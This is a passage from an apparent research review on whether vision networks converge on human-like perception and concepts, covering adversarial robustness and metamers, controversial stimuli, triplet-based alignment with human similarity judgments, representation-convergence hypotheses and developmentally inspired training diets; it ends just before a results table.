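Adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognisable to people, but the improvement apparently does not grow in proportion to the robustness the training produces. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because of the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant.

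Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust in their tests. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with a fixed imitation of V1. The filtered version had much more recognisable metamers. This comparison is uncertain because networks with the imitation V1 may have seemed more robust than they are. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to leave these networks out of their survey because a standard set of attacks couldn't run on them properly.

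When Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on other networks, those networks failed to recognise mostly the same ones as people did. Most of these failures therefore reflect quirks of the network that generated the image, which is insensitive to some differences that other networks and people respond to. Adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

If each network has its own quirks, making one image for several networks at once should cancel the quirks and leave what the networks have in common. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching networks every ten steps of the search. For groups of convolutional networks, metamers from late layers stayed recognisable. Accuracy on late-layer metamers averaged 42%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

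Groups of vision transformers gave much less benefit. Groups of ordinary transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, and groups of robust ones produced natural-looking images that often got the wrong label. About 25 other networks, rather than people, labelled the images. Feather and colleagues' result makes networks a reasonable substitute for people on average, but people might have labelled the natural-looking images more accurately.

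### Robust networks that contradict each other

A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models confidently disagree about it. People's answers about the image then show which model is closer to them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this method in 2020 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with a robust network more than with an ordinary one. But when the images were made to divide two robust networks, people often couldn't recognise anything in them. A network trained only to tell dogs from ships can't be expected to be right about a picture of neither, so those images were a weak test of the networks' categories.

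Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator could produce. The generator takes 128 numbers that set the details of a picture and two more that set the balance between two categories. An evolutionary search tried 22 settings at a time, favoured the best ones, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. To get a picture that one network calls a golden retriever and another calls a container ship, it minimised

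−log *p*₁(retriever | *x*) − log *p*₂(ship | *x*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give. If both are 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If the second falls to 0.1, the total rises to 2.4, so the search succeeds only when both networks are confident.

The team used four of the best robust networks for ImageNet: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. These label 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Eight categories, from indigo birds to military planes, gave 56 ways to assign two different categories to a pair of networks. With six pairs of networks and three images for each assignment, there were 1,008 images.

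Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two categories and rated how sure they were. Ten people saw each image, and the researchers compared each person's answer with the network's and with the majority answer of the other nine.

| | Agreement with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on images made to target it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, on images made to target it | 50.8% |
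| Swin-L, on images made to target it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, on images made to target it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four networks, on images made to target others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another person, on all images | 81.3% on average |

The four targeted networks often disagreed with people even about clear pictures. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority answer among other people matched theirs about 93% of the time. On a score that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks' answers were weakly linked to people's, and the transformers' answers showed no statistically significant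 link.

### Why the targeted networks scored 50%

The scores near 50% are easy to misread, because the average for the four networks has to be about 50% whatever people choose. On every image, the two targeted networks give opposite answers, and people must choose one of the two. Each response therefore agrees with exactly one network, so the scores of a pair add up to 100%.

The average therefore can't measure how far the networks are from people. The comparison between networks is more informative, and no network stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's outputs, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals. In these simulations, that network scored between 85% and 88% on the images that targeted it. In the real data, Swin-L, the most robust of the four, did no better than ResNet-101, the least robust. Whenever most people agreed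 about an image, one of the two networks confidently gave a different answer.

The search also targeted each network's mistakes. Nobody can do the same to an individual person, because making one image could take up to 11,000 trial pictures, each answered with an exact probability, and making a metamer requires the activity of every unit in a layer. People may have their own blind spots that such a search would reveal. *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by people's responses, which is a step towards finding out. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable in a system that recognises things, because changes to training and design have already reduced them in networks.

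The 17 other networks give a fairer comparison, since neither they nor the individual participants helped make the images. Their agreement with people was 67.3%, 14 percentage points lower than people's agreement with one another. This comparison isn't perfectly even either, because the images were selected to divide networks of a similar kind, not people. The gap could well be smaller on a neutral set of unusual images. Even so, it shows that robust networks differ from people by more than the ordinary variation between individuals.

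### Robust only near photographs

The definition of robustness helps explain how both sets of results can be true. An attacker who changes every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255 moves it a distance of about 6, while two photographs are typically 130 apart. Adversarial training trains the network to keep the same answer within a small region around each training photograph. It does not directly specify where "retriever" should end and "ship" begin in the large spaces between the photographs, where the controversial images can lie.

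The two experiments with people also used different searches. Gaziv and colleagues altered a photograph to make one network more likely to classify it as a frog, so the search could use any frog-like feature, including those people use. Reznik and colleagues looked for images that two robust networks would classify differently. A feature that both networks treat as evidence of a frog doesn't help with this, so the search had to use the features on which they differ. Robust networks can therefore share many useful features with people and still draw category boundaries in different places.

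Other comparisons also suggest that robustness and likeness to people are separate properties. Among the 17 networks, neither accuracy under attack nor size predicted agreement with people. Salvatore and colleagues found that the categories of even highly robust networks have far more dimensions than natural photographs do. In Qian and colleagues' data, robust networks matched monkeys' decisions slightly less well than ordinary networks did.

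Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks' scores on the 106 tests in Brain-Score with their accuracy under attack. A network's average score on the neural tests explained at most 13% of the variance in that accuracy. Its average score on the behavioural tests explained 7.1%, but only for the smallest image changes, of about 0.25/255. They used no changes larger than 1/255, so the survey provides little evidence about differences between strongly robust networks.

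The averages hid large differences between tests. Networks that predicted V1 and V2 responses to textures well tended to be more robust, as did networks that classified cue-conflict images by shape. But on many of the behavioural tests, networks that did better tended to be less robust to the larger changes. So whether a robust network counts as more human-like depends a good deal on which human ability researchers test.

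### Quirks and shared mistakes

If each network's departures from people were purely its own, two networks would agree with each other less often than either agrees with a person. A rough calculation shows by how much. With two possible answers, converting an agreement rate *p* to 2*p* − 1 puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. People's agreement with one another becomes 0.626, and the 17 networks' agreement with people becomes 0.346. If every image had one right answer and all mistakes were independent, two networks would agree at

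0.346² / 0.626 ≈ 0.19

which corresponds to about 60% of images. They actually agreed on 67.2%. So the networks do seem to share some mistakes, although the calculation treats all images as equally hard, and several of the 17 networks belong to the same families.

Other networks usually fail on the same metamers as people do, which suggests that a large part of what each network learns is peculiar to it. This is mildly encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Each network seems to combine features that other networks also find with quirks of its own, and adversarial training removes only some of those quirks.

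A practical check would be to compare the answers of several networks with different designs. If they give the same answer to a strange image, a person is more likely to agree with it than with the answer of one very robust network. But this check can't catch mistakes the networks share, and nearly all the networks in these experiments learned from the same ImageNet photographs.

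## Do networks converge on human groupings of objects?

Someone who has the concept of a dog can recognise one and also knows that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a sofa. Psychologists measure such groupings by asking people which things belong together, and researchers can run a similar test on a network. Networks usually match people in which pictures they group as the same kind of thing, but much less in how they relate the kinds to one another. Networks also partly match each other, and some of what they have in common is also found in people and monkeys.

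### Choosing the odd one out

When shown photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat and asked which is least like the other two, most people choose the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision networks choose the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The task needs no category names, and the third object provides context. A cat goes with a fox when the third object is a starfish, but it might go with a cushion when the third object is a fox. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) treats these contexts as a stand-in for the many situations in which people encounter an object. The collection's 1,854 kinds of object make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and by 2019 people had judged 1.45 million of them. The later THINGS collection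 has 4.7 million judgments.

Many triplets have no clear answer. Lampinen and Greff give the example of lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. On random triplets, the human noise ceiling is about 67%, and guessing is right 33% of the time.

For a vision network, researchers usually work out the choice from the activity in a late layer. They calculate the similarity of two pictures as

*S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ

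where *x*ᵢ is the list of activities for picture *i*. The two pictures with the highest similarity belong together, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for furry animals and one for sandy backgrounds. The fox produces (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (1, 0). The fox and starfish have a similarity of 4, the fox and cat 1, and the starfish and cat 0, so the network rejects the cat. If the background unit had a quarter of its strength, the fox and starfish would have a similarity of only 0.25, and the network would reject the starfish, as people do. The layer already contained the right feature, but gave it too little weight.

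*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an early survey, found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgments. The training data and the task mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not sports or royal objects. The survey concluded that making networks larger would probably not be enough for them to arrive at human concepts. It also found that a linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgments improved agreement on others, much as turning down the background unit does in the example.

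### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) built on that finding in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They suspected that networks captured fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but missed the broad hierarchy in which dogs and fish are both animals. To test this, they collected human judgments on three kinds of triplet: three things from very different categories, three things from the same category, and triplets for testing whether a network could find the boundary between two categories. They then retrained the networks using a method called AligNet and tested them again.

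| Kind of triplet | Networks before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Same category | 46.0–57.7%, but 62.9% for DINOv1 | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary between categories | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A vision transformer trained to classify images scored lowest on very different categories, at 36.1%, which is barely better than guessing. The retrained networks could score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another because the correct answer was the majority choice, which individuals often don't pick.

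The results support only part of the original suspicion. Networks trained to classify images or to match them with text came close to people at the boundaries between categories, which is what their training rewards. CapPa, which learned to write captions, scored lowest at these boundaries, with 70.4%. But most networks were poor at judging similarity within a category. DINOv2, the best network on very different categories, fell 4.5 percentage points short of human agreement on those and 8.2 points short within categories. Overall, the networks were better at telling categories apart than at judging degrees of similarity, whether between very different categories or within one.

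Two general-purpose multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones. Training on both language and pictures was not enough to give them human groupings.

### Teaching networks the human hierarchy

The human judgments cover too few pictures to retrain a large network directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that the network would fit those pictures too closely and forget much of what it knew. AligNet therefore uses a teacher. The team took SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, left its weights unchanged, and added one adjustable step at the end:

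*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

The matrix *W* can strengthen some features and weaken others. The team fitted it to the probability that people would choose each pair, not just to the single answer each person gave. The teacher's own probability that pictures *a* and *b* belong together, out of *a*, *b* and *c*, is

exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (exp(*S*ₐᵦ) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀))

In the example with the weakened background unit, this gives a 54% chance that the fox and cat belong together. The remaining 46% is doubt that a plain answer of "starfish" would leave out. A penalty keeps *W* close to a uniform rescaling, so pictures that were near each other stay near. The finished teacher matched people's choices on 61.7% of new THINGS triplets, not far below the ceiling.

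The team then used the teacher to judge 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. They sorted the photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's similarities and, for each triplet, took two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

Retraining changed the students' internal maps as intended. A vision transformer had placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. Pictures from the same narrow category generally moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories moved apart.

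The students' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. People take longer over difficult triplets, so Muttenthaler and colleagues compared response times with each network's uncertainty. For triplets of objects from very different categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the unaligned networks and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the students. In a separate test on cases where a student and an unaligned network disagreed, every participant agreed with the student more often.

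Retraining also made the networks better at classifying images in most tests. The team tested whether four networks could learn a category from a single labelled photograph, using ten collections of images. Performance improved in 32 of the 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. All the retrained networks improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. They also improved on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points.

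These gains suggest that human groupings help a learner deal with new cases, as defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would expect. But people also defined the categories in these tests, and a network that has learned that people group lizards with mammals will learn the human category "animal" more easily. A more neutral test of whether the human hierarchy is useful would be to have the network predict something that people did not label, such as how an object will move or break.

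AligNet is weak evidence that networks find human groupings on their own, since its networks needed millions of judgments derived from people. It is better evidence that networks can form these groupings from features they already have, because the teacher reached 61.7% by reweighting and mixing SigLIP's existing features. However, some of those features may come from the human-written text in SigLIP's training data.

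### The same choice for different reasons

An odd-one-out score shows how often a network agrees with people but not why. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by treating VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, as another participant. They calculated its choices for 20 million triplets and compared them with the 4.7 million human judgments.

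For each set of choices, a program searched for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that could predict the choices. It gave each object a score of zero or more on every dimension, and treated two objects as similar if they scored highly on the same dimensions. The program kept most scores at zero, since few properties matter for any one object. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions accounted for 91% of the explainable variance in similarity between objects.

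Two experts then examined each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are, such as food or technology. Far more of the network's dimensions were about appearance (such as being round, green or stringy) or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

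Some dimensions that seemed to match in people and VGG-16 differed when Mahner and colleagues compared them picture by picture. Both systems had a dimension that seemed to mean "animal", and the pictures that scored high in both were of animals. But the network also gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and pieces of mesh. It may have learned the dimension partly from the bars and wire in photographs of captive animals, although the researchers did not test this. The usual ways of inspecting a network had not revealed the problem. When the team generated pictures to raise the score on a dimension, the pictures matched the label people had given it.

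The overall similarity structures of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, and the best-matching pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. To find out which dimensions decided a choice, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the probability of the choice changed. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. For example, people might group two objects because both are food, while a network might group them because both are round.

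This is direct evidence that a network, at least an old one, can agree with people on ordinary cases and still have different concepts. VGG-16 had the lowest shape bias of the four networks in the first cue-conflict experiment, so it may be an unusually poor match for people.

### Learning the groupings from language

More recent models seem to group objects more like people do. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from language models and multimodal models for the same 1,854 objects. The 66 dimensions behind these judgments were mostly easy to interpret and grouped objects by meaning, much as people do. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models' choices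 were more consistent with people's than the other models' choices were.

Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. Their conclusion is more favourable than that of Mahner's team, who used much the same task and analysis, so the difference probably lies in the models. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about food, animals and tools, so they can learn that a lizard is an animal without inferring it from pictures.

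Some parts of a concept are easier to learn from language than others. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text formed representations that predicted human judgments and matched brain activity. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, and found that the resemblance did not extend to features that depend on the senses and movement.

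Agreement of this kind may be very useful for AI that has to understand human wishes. But it is little evidence about whether a learner would find the same concepts without us, because people had already put their groupings into the text.

### More abstract tasks

Similarity between objects is fairly concrete. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane people of the Bolivian Amazon. In each task, the participant chose which picture matched a sample. The first task concerned similarity in appearance and meaning, the second the regularity of shapes, and the third relations between things.

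As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices differed more from those of human adults. Even so, the networks' internal activity shared some structure with the responses of every human group, as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). How closely a network matched people depended on its design, size and training, and on whether it had learned from language.

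The study's title suggests that networks may be at an earlier point on a path to human abstraction. That would favour the natural abstraction hypothesis, since further training might take them the rest of the way. But two groups can be equally far from human adults without being close to each other, just as two towns can each be 100 miles from London in opposite directions. To show that there is a single path, we would need evidence that networks make the same choices as monkeys when monkeys choose differently from us, and that as networks become more capable, their choices match children's before they match adults'.

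The difficulty with shapes may also depend on which layer of a network researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of various designs, sizes and kinds of training could match human data on shapes well. In convolutional networks, the last layer matched best, but in vision transformers trained on images and text, a middle layer did. Comparing only the last layers could therefore miss some of what a transformer has in common with people.

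### Do networks agree with one another?

If the world has natural groupings, networks should agree with one another as well as with people. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind the varied appearances of things.

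Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how much the two kinds of model represented the same items as similar. More capable language models matched vision networks better.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this increase came from the measures. Larger networks have more units per layer, and many common similarity measures give higher scores by chance when there are more units. For CKA, the measure Shen and colleagues used, the chance score grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of items. There were only 1,024 items, and some layers had eight times as many units. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two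 networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, so the best score will look high even if the networks have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They then set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores would exceed, and rescaled the real score:

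calibrated score = (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

A score below the threshold becomes zero. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, the correlation between a language model's capability and its match to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a second measure of overall geometry, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But it stayed near 0.85 for a measure that looks only at each item's ten nearest neighbours:

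overlap = average over items *i* of |*N*(*i*) ∩ *M*(*i*)| / 10

where *N*(*i*) and *M*(*i*) are the ten items closest to *i* in the two networks. If seven of the ten are the same, the overlap for that item is 0.7. By chance it would average about 0.01.

The researchers therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement. Two networks might both place dogs close to wolves and chairs close to stools, yet differ in how far they place dogs from chairs. This fits the AligNet results fairly well, since a network can group many similar objects sensibly without connecting those groups in a human hierarchy.

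The correction may also apply to Shen and colleagues' finding that more capable models match the brain better. But their participants viewed thousands of pictures, and the inflation shrinks as the number of pictures grows.

### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that Gröger's team changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. A fair comparison needs a global measure that also ignores exact distances.

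To solve this, they connected all 1,024 items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. Each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share that two networks have in common. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs of models, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the overlap in neighbours.

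The researchers then gave less credit for a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and *τ* now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1, 0.39 when *τ* is 0.1 and almost zero when *τ* is 0.01. At these three settings, the tree measure kept 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original score, and the neighbour measure kept nearly the same shares. The tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are linked, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

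The minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than it seems to. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so some of the close agreement between the two measures follows from how the tree is constructed. Two networks could share most of the tree and still connect the animals to the furniture in quite different places. The strictest settings also require more precision than a shared concept needs. By a rough calculation from the reported shares, the lengths of shared links typically differ by 15% to 20%, and two people who differed that much about how alike a dog and a wolf are would hardly have different concepts.

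So both teams find that networks agree about close relationships, and neither has good evidence that they agree about the broad hierarchy.

### What the shared part contains

Neighbour lists and trees don't show which dimensions of similarity the networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split the similarities in each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions and looked for the same dimensions in the other networks. They used 22,248 photographs of the 1,854 THINGS objects. A dimension's universality is how well it matches the most similar dimension in each other network, averaged across those networks and corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match in every network.

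The dimensions' scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on a single network agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the highest possible score. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from learning.

People looked at the 64 pictures with the highest scores on each of 1,059 dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by what they were, and sometimes also by how they looked.

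Judging a dimension by its highest-scoring pictures can mislead, as it did with the "animal" dimension in VGG-16. A second test used all the pictures to measure how much of the variation in a dimension lay between kinds of object and how much lay between photographs of the same kind. About 78% lay between kinds for the most universal tenth of dimensions, while about 71% lay within kinds for the least universal tenth. The dimensions that networks share therefore depend more on the kind of object than the ones they don't share.

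Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted neurons in monkey IT cortex (correlation 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (correlation 0.76). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted both better than the other half did. But the universal half predicted human choices correctly only 42% of the time, far below the 67% ceiling. The other half was correct 37% of the time, and guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

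Universal dimensions also contributed no more to the similarities within a network's representation than dimensions specific to that network did. A network's representation therefore mixes widely shared groupings with its own, and neither kind clearly dominates. This matches the earlier results on metamers.

More accurate or larger networks did not have more universal dimensions (the correlations were −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.08 with the number of parameters). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that more capable models converge more. But the hypothesis is mainly about very capable models, and many of these 162 networks were older and smaller.

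Fifty dimensions may also leave out much of what brains have in common. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) compared people's fMRI responses to thousands of scenes and found that individuals shared a very large number of dimensions, most too weak for RSA to detect. Networks that agree with people on the strongest groupings could still differ from them on these weaker dimensions.

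### The world or people's pictures?

Networks might share groupings because the world contains them, or because all the networks learned from pictures that people took, labelled or described. Only the first explanation supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. The second would make the groupings convergent abstractions, which could break down when the data change.

Captions don't seem to be necessary for this convergence. Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared nine networks trained on the same pictures. Those trained with captions alone had slightly less universal dimensions than those trained without captions, though the difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions, was the best of the original networks at AligNet's triplets from very different categories.

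The training task affects how universal a network's dimensions are. Among networks of one design that learned from the same photographs of indoor scenes, dimensions were most universal in those trained to name objects or scenes and least universal in the one trained to remove noise. People defined the categories for the naming tasks, so some of the shared structure may come from human labels. All these networks had low universality scores, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set.

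The photographs are harder to rule out as a cause. Changing from one large collection to another hardly affected universality, but these collections all came from people and show similar subjects, such as pets, meals and vehicles. Training on a narrower range of images had a larger effect. In a separate group of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the 0.102 to 0.106 scored by those trained on varied objects. Mahner, Lam and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the choice of training data did not substantially change universality.

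Monkeys provide the best evidence that the convergence comes from the world itself. Their neurons match the universal dimensions better than the private ones, even though monkeys have never learned from captions or the web. But people chose the objects pictured in the test, and Baldassi and colleagues' results suggest that IT cortex may group some of those objects by shape rather than by meaning.

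AligNet shows how easily human data can produce convergence. Networks trained on different tasks arranged the same pictures quite differently, but their arrangements became much more alike after they were retrained to learn from one teacher. Mahner, Lam and colleagues tested nine networks that had been through such training, and eight had gained more universal dimensions. The networks had learned much of their shared structure from human judgments, though someone who saw only the final networks might think they had all discovered it in the world.

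Mahner, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their networks all perform tasks that people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects. A stronger test would compare networks trained on images of little interest to people, using pictures that nobody chose for showing a recognisable object.

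## What makes a network see more like a person?

To find out what makes a network more human-like, researchers can train several networks that differ in only one condition. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, using images that have little to do with everyday human life.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

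The team trained three copies of one network from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from everyday photographs, taken from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. Another learned from satellite images, and the last from microscope images of cells. The network was a version of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without human labels. All three copies had 300 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps.

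Raugel and colleagues then compared the networks with brain responses to everyday photographs, using fMRI scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four others. They used ridge regression to predict the responses from each network's activity. They also checked whether deeper layers matched brain areas further from V1 and responses that came later.

Training on each kind of image improved all three measures. Even a network trained only on images of cells became better at predicting brain responses to ordinary scenes. But the network trained on everyday photographs scored significantly higher than the other two on every measure. Its advantage appeared in both V1 and the frontal cortex.

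The improvement in all three networks suggests that very different kinds of images share some useful features, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. The gap between the networks suggests that the rest of the match to the brain depends on learning from scenes like the ones people see. But the brain data also came from everyday photographs, so the other two networks were tested on an unfamiliar kind of picture. To find out whether they process all images less like a brain, researchers would also have to scan people looking at images of cells and satellite images.

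### Size and length of training

Size mattered much less. Raugel and colleagues trained four versions of DINOv3 on 1.7 billion everyday photographs, changing only the size of the network.

| Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI responses |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fifty-fold increase in network size raised the average match to brain activity by about 11%. The gains were largest in frontal areas and smallest in V1 and V2. The averages are low partly because they include many points in the brain that respond weakly to pictures.

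The team also followed a version with 7 billion parameters through its training. Its average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, and it reached half its final value after 2% of the training. The final value is lower than that of the smallest network in the table, so the two sets of averages may not be directly comparable.

The 7-billion-parameter network came to match different brain areas at different points in training. Its scores for V1 and V2 reached half their final values early, and its scores for frontal areas did so last. Areas further from V1 tended to reach this point later (a correlation of 0.91). Areas that reached it later also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (0.88) and have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85).

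Raugel and colleagues suggest that training a network may therefore mimic how the cortex matures. The evidence is limited because it covers only adult brains and at most 15 areas. Cortical expansion and myelin also tend to change from the back of the brain to the front, so the correlations are not independent. A simpler explanation is that any layered learning system has to detect edges before it can detect objects.

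### Starting with poor eyesight

A newborn's vision is blurred, almost colourless and insensitive to faint contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting this way helps a network. They gathered measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, then altered the training photographs to imitate vision at each age in turn.

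For sharpness, they blurred each photograph less as simulated age increased. In a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity corresponds to one of 0.3 pixels. For colour, they mixed each photograph with a grey copy of itself and gradually reduced the share of grey.

For contrast, they broke each photograph into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deleted every wave weaker than a threshold:

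*T* = *β* *P* (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1)

Here *P* is the power of the strongest wave, *C* is contrast sensitivity at *t* months of age, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* and *λ* are constants. In one version, *β* was 0.0001, so if *C* is 0 at birth, the network loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. Even this low threshold can remove fine texture, which is usually far weaker in a photograph than the broad areas of light and dark.

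An ordinary ResNet-50, trained on 1.5 million clear photographs, had a shape bias of 0.34 and labelled 63.0% of test photographs correctly. Lu and colleagues compared it with three versions of the diet:

- The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%.
- A balanced version had a shape bias of 0.83 and an accuracy of about 58.7%.
- The version tuned for shape, at the expense of accuracy, had a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range.

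The versions differed mainly in how quickly their simulated eyesight matured. All the networks went through their photographs 300 times. In the version tuned for accuracy, each pass represented four months of a child's development, so it reached adult eyesight after 75 passes. The version tuned for shape advanced one month per pass and reached adult eyesight only at the end of training.

The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs and in networks that learned without labels. The image generators that Jaini and colleagues tested relied on shape even more, although Lu and colleagues call their own result the strongest yet reported. Lu and colleagues' result is more notable for how few training images it required, since ViT-22B needed thousands of times as many to reach a similar score.

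### Contrast and order

To find out which part of the diet mattered, the team trained networks on each part alone and on every combination. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73. Blur alone raised it only to 0.41, and blur with reduced colour to 0.44. All three together raised it to 0.85. Each condition had only one network, so small differences mean little, but the effect of contrast is large.

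This was unexpected because earlier studies had focused on blur. Blur removes all fine detail, including sharp outlines. A contrast threshold removes faint detail, which is mostly texture, and keeps strong patterns, which carry more of an object's overall structure.

Any training on degraded pictures might have had the same effect, so Lu and colleagues also ran the diet with its stages in random order. These networks saw the same range of blur, contrast and colour, but with clear and degraded pictures mixed throughout training. After the first 20 months of simulated development, the networks trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias. They kept it even as the pictures became clearer and showed more texture, so early learning had a lasting effect on which cues they used.

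Something similar may happen in people. Lu and colleagues note that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgery, and suggest that these children miss part of the usual slow development.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

The researchers had chosen their versions of the diet partly by shape bias, so a different test was important. They used 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose contents form the shape of something else, such as a cat or a guitar. The table shows the share of pictures in which each network named the hidden shape.

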